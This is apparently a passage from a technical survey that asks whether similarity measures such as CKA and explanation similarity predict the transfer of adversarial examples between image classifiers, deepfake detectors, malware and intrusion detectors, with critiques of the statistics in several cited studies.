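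Show the same $m$ images to both networks and write their activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per unit. The matrix $K=XX^\top$ contains the dot product between every two images in the first network, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for the second. With $H=I-\frac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which subtracts each unit's average,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle HKH,\,HLH\rangle}{\|HKH\|\,\|HLH\|},$$

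where $\langle A,B\rangle$ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of image similarities, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if someone rotates or rescales a whole representation.

CKA changes if someone rescales only some of the units. Suppose a network's two hidden units have activations $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$ on four images, and someone multiplies the first unit's activations by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The output is the same for every input, so every attack transfers, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.71. CKA therefore lacks implementation invariance, which the plain Gradient and Integrated Gradients both have. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes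 the general point that an altered input does the same harm to two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal representations are not aligned.

CKA can also overstate how similarly two models respond to attacks. If two models share these hidden units but one uses only the first for its score and the other uses only the second, their CKA is 1. An attack that changes only the first unit fools the model that uses it and has no effect on the other.

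### CKA and transfer among twenty image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared CKA with transfer for 20 convolutional networks, including AlexNet and several VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets. CKA scores for pairs of networks varied little, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A second score, which compares only layers at similar depths, had a wider range of 0.40 to 0.75 but predicted transfer no better.

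They attacked the networks in 14 ways. In eight of these, the average transfer rate was between 92% and 94% and varied little between networks, which left almost no variation for CKA to predict. These rates are also suspicious, because direct attacks succeeded only about 87% of the time, and a transferred attack shouldn't normally do better than a direct one. The rates may include mistakes that the networks would have made without an attack.

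Klause and Bunzel took each network in turn as the source and correlated its similarity to the other networks with the transfer rates. They found signs of a relationship for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets but none for the ResNets and RegNets, and no attack showed a consistent relationship across all networks. The signs they found are doubtful because they used absolute values, so attacks that transferred worse to more similar networks would also have counted as a relationship. For AlexNet, some of the highest correlations also came from transfer rates that differed by only 7 percentage points.

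Klause and Bunzel gave a decision tree the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. It seemed to do much better on some types of attack, but on all attacks together it did worse than always guessing the average. For black-box attacks, which need only the source model's outputs, it predicted the transfer rate to within 1 percentage point in 74% of test cases, and in 96% when the attack aimed at a particular wrong label. Results were nearly as good for the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that works.

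The tree's good results may have little to do with similarity. Klause and Bunzel tested it on a random fifth of the data, so the same networks could appear in both training and test pairs. The number of layers largely identifies a network, so the tree could have learned how easy each network is to fool. A better test would hold out whole networks and compare the tree with one trained only on layer counts. SqueezeNet and MNASNet, the pair with the highest CKA, had one of the lowest transfer rates under the attacks that the tree predicted well.

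Yet Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite this work as showing that CKA can estimate attack success. They recommend testing a new model with attacks from at least one source with high CKA to it (for example, above 0.55) and at least one with low CKA (for example, below 0.35). Using varied sources is sensible, but the paper reports no new experiment showing that CKA is a good way to choose them.

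### A correlation of 0.56 that points the wrong way

Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. They ran the same images through five networks pretrained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target networks, they used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the source's representations on a two-dimensional map, then placed the target's representations on the same map. They compared the two sets of points using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other. The attack was a single step along the sign of the source's gradient, with a budget of about 8/255.

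They conclude that shared features correlate with successful transfer at 0.56. But they calculated a correlation of −0.56 between the distance and the target's accuracy under attack. Low accuracy means the attack worked, as they say, so the negative correlation means that attacks worked better between networks that were further apart, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

The result also comes almost entirely from differences between the three image collections. The table covers the 53 pairs in the study's appendix that have a distance.

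| Images | Pairs | Average distance | Average accuracy under attack | Correlation within the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 20 | 0.69 | 37% | −0.14 |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 16 | 0.46 | 72% | 0.04 |
| SI-Score (objects on varied backgrounds) | 17 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.39 |

Fashion-MNIST had the largest distances and the lowest accuracies, and the reverse was true of SI-Score, so pooling the collections produces a strong negative correlation. Little of that correlation remains within each collection. The correlation of 0.39 on SI-Score is in the direction that Dale and colleagues expected, but it comes from only five networks. On Fashion-MNIST, Inception-v3's accuracy was 10% whichever network was the source, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, so differences in similarity couldn't explain anything about that target.

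### Backbone, pretraining and training data in deepfake detectors

The evidence for architecture and training history is much better. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compares 60 detectors that label images of faces as real or manipulated. The detectors cover every combination of six backbones (standard network designs, three convolutional and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swaps, and the fifth contained all four kinds.

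For each detector, the team altered 2,000 manipulated images to make them pass as real, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for a change that still works after small rotations, shifts and noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were computed on. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, counting only images that the target detector had classified correctly.

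To isolate the effect of the backbone, the team grouped source-target pairs that matched in everything else. In one group, for instance, the sources were pretrained on ImageNet and trained on face swaps, and the targets were pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited faces. Within each group, the team subtracted the average transfer rate of pairs with different backbones from that of pairs with the same backbone, then averaged the differences over all groups. They did the same for the other characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the transfer rate.

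| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they are large compared with the average transfer rates. A customer could learn the facts behind them from a supplier without sending any queries. Any explanation-based measure should have to predict better than these facts do, at least when suppliers are willing to disclose them.

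Sharing a backbone matters most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data matter most for CW-EOT. A measure that gives each pair of models one score regardless of the attack can't rank the pairs correctly for both attacks when the pairs rank differently under each.

The study did not measure gradients or representations, so it can't show whether detectors with the same backbone fall to the same attacks because their gradients are aligned, or whether explanation similarity would have improved the predictions. It also has no retraining baseline, because the team trained each combination only once.

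Choosing a detector with a different training history gives less protection than the average rates suggest. If an attacker could use the best available source and attack for each image, 64.5% of the images would fool the target on average, even after excluding sources that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all its manipulated training images. This is an upper bound, since the attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version of each image to use.

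### When transfer itself defines similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, reverse the usual inference. Instead of using similarity to predict transfer, they treat transfer as the measure of similarity. For models $A$ and $B$, let $t_{A\to B}$ be the percentage of attacks computed on $A$ that fool $B$, counting only images that both models classify correctly. Their score is

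$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big(\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{t_{A\to B}+t_{B\to A}}{2}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A transfer rate of 100% in both directions gives the maximum, $\log 100\approx4.6$.

They applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers, chosen from a narrow accuracy range (79% to 83%) so that differences in accuracy wouldn't distort the comparison. The average score was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights scored 4.23, or about 69%, and those trained with different methods scored 3.27, or about 26%. Retraining a model therefore changes its weaknesses somewhat, but much less than replacing it with another design. Of 13 architectural features, the basic type of network (such as convolutional or transformer) mattered most for similarity.

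This is useful evidence that architecture predicts transfer. But using the SAT score as a predictor would be circular. Computing it requires attacking each model and counting how many of the attacks fool the other, so correlating it with the transfer rates of the same attacks would compare those rates with a version of themselves. The correlation would be high whatever the reason for transfer, and it wouldn't help predict transfer between models that hadn't already been tested.

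The SAT score can still predict other outcomes. Hwang and colleagues found that combining two models reduced errors more when their score was lower. They also report that scores from different attacks agree closely, so testing a pair with one attack may indicate how well another will transfer between them. But because the score is symmetric, it doesn't show whether attacks transfer better in one direction than the other.

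### Why pairs of models are not independent

A set of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or twice as many if the direction of the attack matters. Hwang and colleagues compare 69 models, which form 2,346 pairs, and report a correlation of −0.32 between the similarity of two models and the benefit of combining them, with a p-value of approximately zero. That p-value seems to treat the pairs as independent observations, but each model appears in 68 of them, so one unusual model can affect all 68.

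Consider five models, A to E, with the following similarities and transfer rates.

| Pair | Similarity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 40% |
| A and C | 0.5 | 50% |
| A and D | 0.5 | 60% |
| B and C | 0.7 | 60% |
| B and D | 0.7 | 50% |
| C and D | 0.7 | 40% |
| E and each of the others (four pairs) | 0.1 | 10% |

Over all ten pairs, the correlation is 0.91, and the usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.0003. But among A, B, C and D the correlation is exactly zero. The whole result comes from E, which is unlike the others and also transfers poorly. The four pairs that include E amount to a single observation, since E may transfer poorly for reasons unrelated to similarity.

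One remedy is to leave out each model in turn, together with all its pairs, and see how much the result changes. The deepfake study calculates its margins of error this way. If $r_{(-g)}$ is the correlation without model $g$ and $\bar r$ is the average of these values, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{g}\big(r_{(-g)}-\bar r\big)^2}.$$

In the example, the correlation is 0.96 without A, 0.86 without B, 0.92 without C, 0.99 without D and 0 without E. The standard error is 0.75, so a correlation of 0.91 is no longer convincing.

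A permutation test also treats the model as the unit. It shuffles the models' names in the table of similarities, keeps the transfer rates in place, and recalculates the correlation. Of the 120 possible orders of the five models, the 24 that leave E in place give 0.91 again and the rest give less, so the p-value is $24/120=0.2$. Shuffling the ten similarities individually would be wrong, because it would break up the pattern that E creates.

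Researchers can also resample whole models at random. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of when language models give the same wrong answers. For each of the 703 pairs formed by 38 models, they measured how much more a compression program could shorten the two models' answers together than separately. To calculate the uncertainty on each benchmark, they drew 2,000 random samples of models, not pairs, and recomputed the result each time.

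Pairs of models whose outputs differed more shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 across ten benchmarks. This correlation is adjusted for how similar the answers were in meaning, how accurate the two models were, and how much their accuracies differed. The 95% interval, −0.31 to −0.12, reflects variation between benchmarks but not between sets of models, because all ten benchmarks used the same 38. The study examined ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, but its methods would work equally well for transfer rates.

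### Separating similarity from family and accuracy

Resampling gives a margin of error but doesn't remove the influence of other factors. If attacks transfer better within families, a measure that only reflects whether two models belong to the same family will correlate with transfer. Testing whether the measure adds anything beyond family requires comparing pairs with the same family relationship, as the deepfake team did, or shuffling model names only within families. The relationship can even reverse across families. For attacks on language models, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation between CKA and transfer of 0.91 within families and −0.34 across them.

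Some models also make better sources than others, and some are easier to fool. Accuracy is one possible reason. If $T_{st}$ is the transfer rate from source $s$ to target $t$, it can be split into

$$T_{st}=\mu+a_s+b_t+e_{st},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $b_t$ is the weakness of the target and $e_{st}$ is what remains for this particular pair. Similarity is a property of the pair, so its real test is whether it predicts $e_{st}$. In the five-model example, where both directions have the same rate, subtracting such model effects from both columns reduces the correlation from 0.91 to zero.

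### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would measure every predictor (backbone, pretraining, training data, shared mistakes, CKA, gradient alignment and explanation similarity) on the same models. It would include several model families with several models each, and train each design more than once. It would predict transfer for models not used to fit the predictions, and report how much explanation similarity improves on what the supplier's answers already reveal. Because the deepfake results depend so much on the attack, it would also need more than one attack and a clear rule for setting the budget.

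The attack budget alone can change which group of models transfers attacks more often. *FlyHack* (2026) measures gradient similarity and attack transfer for 50 models of the fly's visual system and six ordinary convolutional networks. The fly models had more similar gradients, with an average cosine of 0.14, compared with −0.08 for convolutional networks of the same size. Attacks transferred more often between fly models than between convolutional networks when the budget was fixed (61% against 50%), but less often when it was set separately for each source model (15% against 29%). The figures for the convolutional networks come from only six source–target pairs per condition, so the paper presents these comparisons as descriptive.

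None of these studies makes the full comparison. The work on LIME-based distances didn't control for architecture, Klause and Bunzel had no explanation vectors, and the deepfake team had neither gradients nor explanations. The deepfake detectors would be a good starting point for one, because the team has released the altered images, the full table of transfer rates and the detector configurations.

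## How far explanations change with the explanation method and with retraining

Two models' explanations can differ even when the models work in much the same way. The explanation method may be unstable, or retraining either model from a new random seed might change its explanations just as much. Similar explanations can also mislead, because some methods produce identical explanations for models that are vulnerable to different attacks.

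### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of explanation methods on security tasks. They rebuilt four detectors that use neural networks:

- Drebin+, which detects Android malware from features like Drebin's
- Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files from 135 features
- DAMD, which detects Android malware from the app's raw instructions
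- VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code

Each detector's decisions were explained with six methods: plain Gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single linear model.

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" compared explanation methods on six criteria: how quickly removing the top features lowers the detector's score, how few features receive most of the relevance, whether every input gets a usable explanation, whether repeated runs agree, how long a run takes, and how well the method resists deliberate manipulation. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation did best overall. The methods' top ten features differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker each method chose a different set.

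LIME, LEMNA and SHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, so their explanations can also change between runs on the same input and model. The table shows the average overlap of the top features between such runs, using the top 50 features for DAMD and the top 10 for the others.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| LEMNA | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
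| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A LIME overlap of 0.04 between two Android detectors like DAMD would not show how they differ, since repeated LIME runs on a single detector have the same overlap. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input, while some DAMD inputs have more than 500,000 features, so more copies would probably help. Randomness can also come from the data SHAP uses to fill in missing features, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out.

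For cosine similarity, one can roughly correct for this noise. Suppose each run returns the model's true vector plus independent noise that averages to zero. If $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the cosines between two runs on model A and two runs on model B, then with many features

$$\text{measured cosine}\approx\text{true cosine}\times\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}.$$

If explanations of the same model from repeated runs have a cosine of 0.5 for both models, a measured cosine of 0.4 between the models suggests a true value of about 0.8. Using the same random copies for both models ensures that identical models get identical explanations, but a different set of copies could still change the ranking of pairs of non-identical models.

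More copies don't always help. On Drebin+, switching off features of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so nearly all copies get the same label and the regression has little variation to fit. Only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies change class. Warnecke and colleagues estimate that more than 65% of the whole dataset gets a degenerate explanation, sometimes consisting only of zeros. Comparing two detectors by their explanations of harmless apps would therefore reveal little.

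They also trained copies of two detectors on the detectors' predictions, using networks with one, two and three layers, and explained them all with relevance propagation. On Drebin+, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original and about 85% with each other. On Mimicus+, the overlap was about 55%. The copies' explanations were closer to the original's than the explanations LIME, LEMNA or SHAP produced for the original, so changing the method mattered more here than replacing the network. It is harder to judge whether 70% is low for a copy, because they didn't retrain the original with other seeds.

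### Two features that are always equal

Explanation methods can also disagree without any randomness, because they measure different things. Suppose that features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 in half the files in the data and both 0 in the other half. Model A's score is $x_1$ and model B's is $x_2$, and each flags a file if its score is at least 0.5. The models give every file the same score, so no test on this data can distinguish them.

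SHAP needs a rule for features whose values it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP fills them in from other files at random, ignoring the known features. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that occur together with the known ones. For a file with $x_1=x_2=1$, the explanations are:

| Version of SHAP | Model A | Model B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
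| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 |

Under conditional SHAP, A's unused feature $x_2$ gets credit because it reveals $x_1$. Learning that $x_2=1$ raises A's expected score from 0.5 to 1 when nothing else is known, but doesn't change it when $x_1$ is already known. The credit for $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

If an attacker sets $x_1$ to 0 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, A's score falls to 0 and A misses the file, while B's score stays at 1. Interventional SHAP and the plain Gradient, which is $(1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B, both predict this correctly. They measure how the score changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed, as in this attack. Conditional SHAP instead relies on a correlation between the features, which the attack breaks.

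If both features come from the same bytes of the file, however, the attacker may be unable to change one without the other. Every possible attack then fools both models, and conditional SHAP makes the right prediction. For linear models, one can build this restriction into the comparison. Let $P$ be the projection onto the changes that the attacker can make, so that $P\delta=\delta$ for every allowed change $\delta$. Then

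$$w\cdot\delta=w\cdot P\delta=(Pw)\cdot\delta,$$

and only $Pw$ matters. For an $L_2$ budget, the measure that predicts transfer is therefore $\cos(Pw_s,Pw_t)$ instead of $\cos(w_s,w_t)$. If the two features can change freely, $P$ does nothing and the cosine is 0. If they must change together, both weight vectors become $(0.5,0.5)$ and the cosine is 1. If only $x_1$ can change, B's vector becomes zero, which means that no allowed attack affects it.

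### Redundant features in malware data

Partly redundant features are common in malware data, though exact duplicates are rare. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examined three collections of Windows programs: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, features describing byte counts, text strings and entropy were correlated across groups. In EMBER-2024, which they analysed with a different measure, groups such as the file header and the imported functions carried extra information when combined.

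They prove that if $m$ features encode the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each feature $1/m$ of the credit. Models A and B are the case $m=2$. They also prove that a feature the model doesn't use can get positive relevance with one dataset and negative relevance with another. Two auditors could therefore explain the same detector with different data and disagree on whether a feature counts as evidence of malware. Interventional SHAP avoids both problems, but it runs the model on combinations of features from different files that no real program would have.

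To test the $1/m$ rule, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 features to EMBER-2018. With LightGBM, a detector that combines many decision trees, the original features' total relevance fell from 4.08 to 2.06. This 49.5% drop is close to the 50% that the rule predicts. The copies received 2.26, and accuracy didn't change.

They then added up to 100 copies per group of features. LightGBM's loss of relevance settled at 40–50%, with an average of 44.6%. The loss varied far more for XGBoost, a similar type of detector. Its average was 37.9% and its median 28.9%, but some groups lost more than 80% and a few gained relevance.

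Mohseni and colleagues seem to have retrained the detector, although they conclude that it stayed fixed and only SHAP's division of credit changed. They explain the results by how the trees choose between identical features when they split the data, but a fixed detector can't start splitting on features that it never saw in training. If they did retrain it, the new detector really does use the copies, so SHAP was right to move the credit, and an attacker who changes only the originals will lower the detector's score less than before. The experiment would then show how retraining distributes the model's reliance among redundant features, rather than an error in the explanation.

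Adding up the relevance of redundant features before comparing models would make the comparison less sensitive to such copies. But it would also give A and B a similarity of 1, so it's safe only for features that the attacker has to change together.

### Explanations built on impossible inputs

Network intrusion detectors classify records of traffic, and many combinations of feature values can't occur in a real record. For example, the average packet can't be longer than the longest one, and traffic that doesn't use TCP, a common internet protocol, can't have TCP flags. LIME and SHAP often create records with impossible combinations when they alter an input.

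*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) shows why using only valid records matters for comparing models. Two detectors that respond identically to all valid records get the same explanation from a method that uses only those records. If the method also uses invalid records, the explanations can differ because of behaviour that no real traffic triggers. For gradient-based methods, the explanations are guaranteed to match only if the detectors also have the same gradients on valid records. For example, if $v=0$ in every valid record, the functions $f(u,v)=0$ and $g(u,v)=v$ agree on all valid records, but their gradients there differ.

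One study adapted LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to take protocol rules into account, and tested them on four datasets with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset tested with LIME, the standard version returned the same top features on every run, which made it look perfectly reliable. When LIME took the protocol rules into account, the average overlap between runs in these six fell to 0.575.

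In the other six combinations, the rules raised the average overlap from standard LIME's 0.31 to 0.58. Across all twelve combinations, the average overlap fell from 0.66 to 0.58, although the values became more uniform. The new version changes both how LIME draws its copies and how it repairs them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. But it does show that perfect repeatability can come from the way a method makes its copies.

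Explanations from different combinations of model and method agreed little, with average rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.31 on the four datasets. Many of the compared pairs differed in both model and method, but LIME and SHAP disagreed even on the same neural network, with a rank correlation of −0.14 on the NSL-KDD dataset.

The audit doesn't measure how much relevance falls on features that an attacker can't validly change. One of its attack experiments gives indirect evidence that such features matter. A one-step gradient attack on the neural network evaded detection on 63.7% of records, but on only 51.5% after the team restored the protocol rules. For an attack with several steps, the rate fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. Part of the success therefore depended on invalid changes, though an attacker who followed the rules from the start might do better than the lower rates.

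Someone comparing two detectors should therefore ignore the relevance assigned to features that the attacker can't change, or use the projection described above. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applies a similar restriction when testing how stable explanations are for detectors that protect internet-connected devices. It slightly varies continuous features but leaves protocol fields, flags and counts unchanged.

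### The retraining baseline

The same training program from one supplier could produce both model A and model B. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ learns by gradient descent. Since $x_1=x_2$ in every training example, both weights receive the same update at each step. Training brings their sum to the right value, say 1, but never changes the difference between them. If the random starting weights are $(0.6,-0.4)$, training ends at $(1,0)$, which is model A. If they are $(-0.4,0.6)$, it ends at $(0,1)$, which is model B.

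A penalty on large weights would remove this effect by shrinking the difference, so both runs would end near $(0.5,0.5)$. This fits the earlier result of Demontis and colleagues that strongly regularised models had much better aligned gradients than weakly regularised ones.

The retraining baseline is the explanation similarity between models that differ only in their random seed. If two suppliers' detectors have a similarity of 0.3, and retrained versions of each detector are also only 0.3 similar to each other, the comparison gives no evidence that the suppliers' designs differ. If retrained versions typically score 0.9, a similarity of 0.3 between suppliers is evidence that they do. A difference that comes entirely from the seed can still matter to an attacker, as it does for A and B.

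In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured this baseline on seven datasets. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 neural networks with different seeds, sampled 24 of them, and compared the plain Gradient explanations of all 276 pairs on the same inputs. For reference, they also compared explanations of different inputs from the same network.

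| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, two seeds | Top-5 overlap, two inputs | Rank correlation, two seeds | Rank correlation, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds shared on average between one and two of their five most relevant features. On Seizure, changing the seed altered the explanation about as much as switching to another patient's data. On Adult, explanations were fairly stable. Because the effect of retraining varies this much, the baseline for it has to come from the dataset and type of model in question. When Black and colleagues left out a single training example instead of changing the seed, the top-5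 overlap on German Credit was still only 0.49.

They also prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and yet have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The construction starts with any bounded, continuous function that has the desired gradients. It adds a large constant where the original classifier's label is positive and subtracts that constant where the label is negative, so that the function's sign matches the label. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so only a thin strip along the decision boundary needs adjusting.

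Any altered input that fools one of these classifiers also fools the other, however low their gradient similarity, though an attacker who follows one model's gradient may have trouble finding such an input. A and B agree on the data but not on every possible input, so an altered input that fools one may not fool the other.

Averaging the explanations of several models makes them more consistent. Black and colleagues found that this roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. A simple model shows why. Suppose any two individual models have an explanation cosine of $c$ because they share one component and differ in independent ones. If one averages $n$ models and compares the result with the average of another $n$, the cosine is

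$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}.$$

With $c=0.25$ and $n=15$, it is 0.83. An average over 15 models therefore describes what the training method tends to produce, but the explanations of the one model a customer buys still have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of any other.

### Equally accurate models in newer studies

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only inputs on which all five models agreed. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

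Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to the type of model and argues that retraining explains none of it, because XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. This is probably not a real test of retraining, since XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling and changing the seed most likely produced the same model again. The study also used one version of SHAP for trees and another for the logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model.

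In a further experiment that included neural networks, the explanations of two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model. This suggests that the difference in design accounts for little of the disagreement between the two types of model.

The paper also offers a proof that tree models with the same predictions get the same SHAP values once there is enough data. A tree that splits only on $x_1$ and one that splits only on $x_2$ are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions however much data there is, but SHAP for trees gives all the credit to the feature each one uses.

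To test which source of randomness in training matters most, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks. Only one source varied within each group: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They used three tabular and two image datasets. Using four explanation methods, they compared explanations between pairs of equally good models that predicted the same class.

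On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap of top features the most, about as much as varying everything at once. On images, the three sources of variation differed less. A baseline overlap measured by reshuffling only the data, with the starting weights fixed, would therefore often be too high. Detectors fine-tuned from the same public model are an exception because they share most of their starting weights, so their baseline should keep those shared weights fixed.

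A developer can train several models of each design and check whether their explanations are less similar between designs than within them. A permutation test that shuffles the design labels among the models shows whether the difference could be due to chance. With three models of each design, there are only 10 ways to divide them into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 10%. With five of each, there are 126 ways, so it can be as low as 0.8%. A buyer can't retrain a supplier's detector but could ask the supplier for a second version trained with another seed.

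### How routine choices change the score

Even with a stable method and a good baseline, seemingly minor choices can raise or lower the measured similarity. Suppose two linear models, M and N, have scores $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Their gradients are equal on the first feature and opposite on the second, so the cosine between them is 0.

| Choice | M | N | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
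| Plain Gradient, after dividing feature 1 by 10 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Plain Gradient, after dividing feature 2 by 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients at (1, 1), baseline (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients at (1, 1), baseline (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Absolute values of the Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Gradient\*Input, averaged over inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
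| Gradient\*Input, averaged over inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Preprocessing can change a gradient explanation because a gradient depends on the units of each feature. The right units for predicting an attack are the ones used to measure the attacker's budget. Rescaling a feature doesn't change Gradient\*Input, but shifting the feature, for instance by subtracting its average, does.

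Explanation methods that compare an input with a baseline give zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in both, even if the models being compared use that feature differently. In the intrusion detection audit, explanations from the modified versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had rank correlations with each other above 0.91 on three of the four datasets. Both methods were applied to the same neural network and used the same rule to choose a baseline, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right.

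Taking absolute values can't lower a cosine, because it leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged and makes every product of two entries positive or zero. But it can lower a rank correlation. The vectors $(-3,1,2)$ and $(-1,2,3)$ put the features in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but it falls to −0.5 when absolute values are taken. For attacks that can both raise and lower feature values, the comparison should keep the signs.

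The last two rows of the table show comparisons of averaged explanations, but the cosine on each individual input in those rows is 0. Computing the cosine between the models' explanations for each input, then averaging the cosines, avoids this problem.

Top-$k$ overlap also depends on $k$. On average, two random rankings of $d$ features share a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ features, which is 5% for the top twentieth and 25% for the top quarter. Apicella and colleagues tried both sizes, and the overlap between networks rose with $k$. Subtracting $k/d$ from the overlap and dividing by $1-k/d$ gives a score that averages 0 for random rankings and equals 1 for identical sets. An overlap of 0.4 becomes 0.37 for the top twentieth and 0.2 for the top quarter.

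## Models whose explanations and behaviour come apart

Even with a noiseless explanation method and a good retraining baseline, comparing explanations can give the wrong answer. Two models can have unrelated explanations even though they make the same decision on every possible input, or matching explanations even though they are vulnerable to different attacks. Some of these mismatches result from how explanation methods work, and whoever trains a model can also create them on purpose.

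### Adding the same function to every class score

Most neural networks compute one score $f_i(x)$ per class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function $h(x)$ to every score. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by $e^{h(x)}$, which cancels, so no probability changes. But the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla h(x)$, and $h$ can be any differentiable function.

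Suppose a detector has the scores $f_{\text{malware}}=2x_1$ and $f_{\text{harmless}}=0$, so only $x_1$ affects its decisions. Adding $h(x)=5x_2-2x_1$ to both scores gives a second detector. The table compares the two detectors at the input $(1,1)$, a malicious file.

| | Original | After adding $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Malware score | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless score | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of malware | 0.88 | 0.88 |
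| Gradient of the malware score | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the score difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
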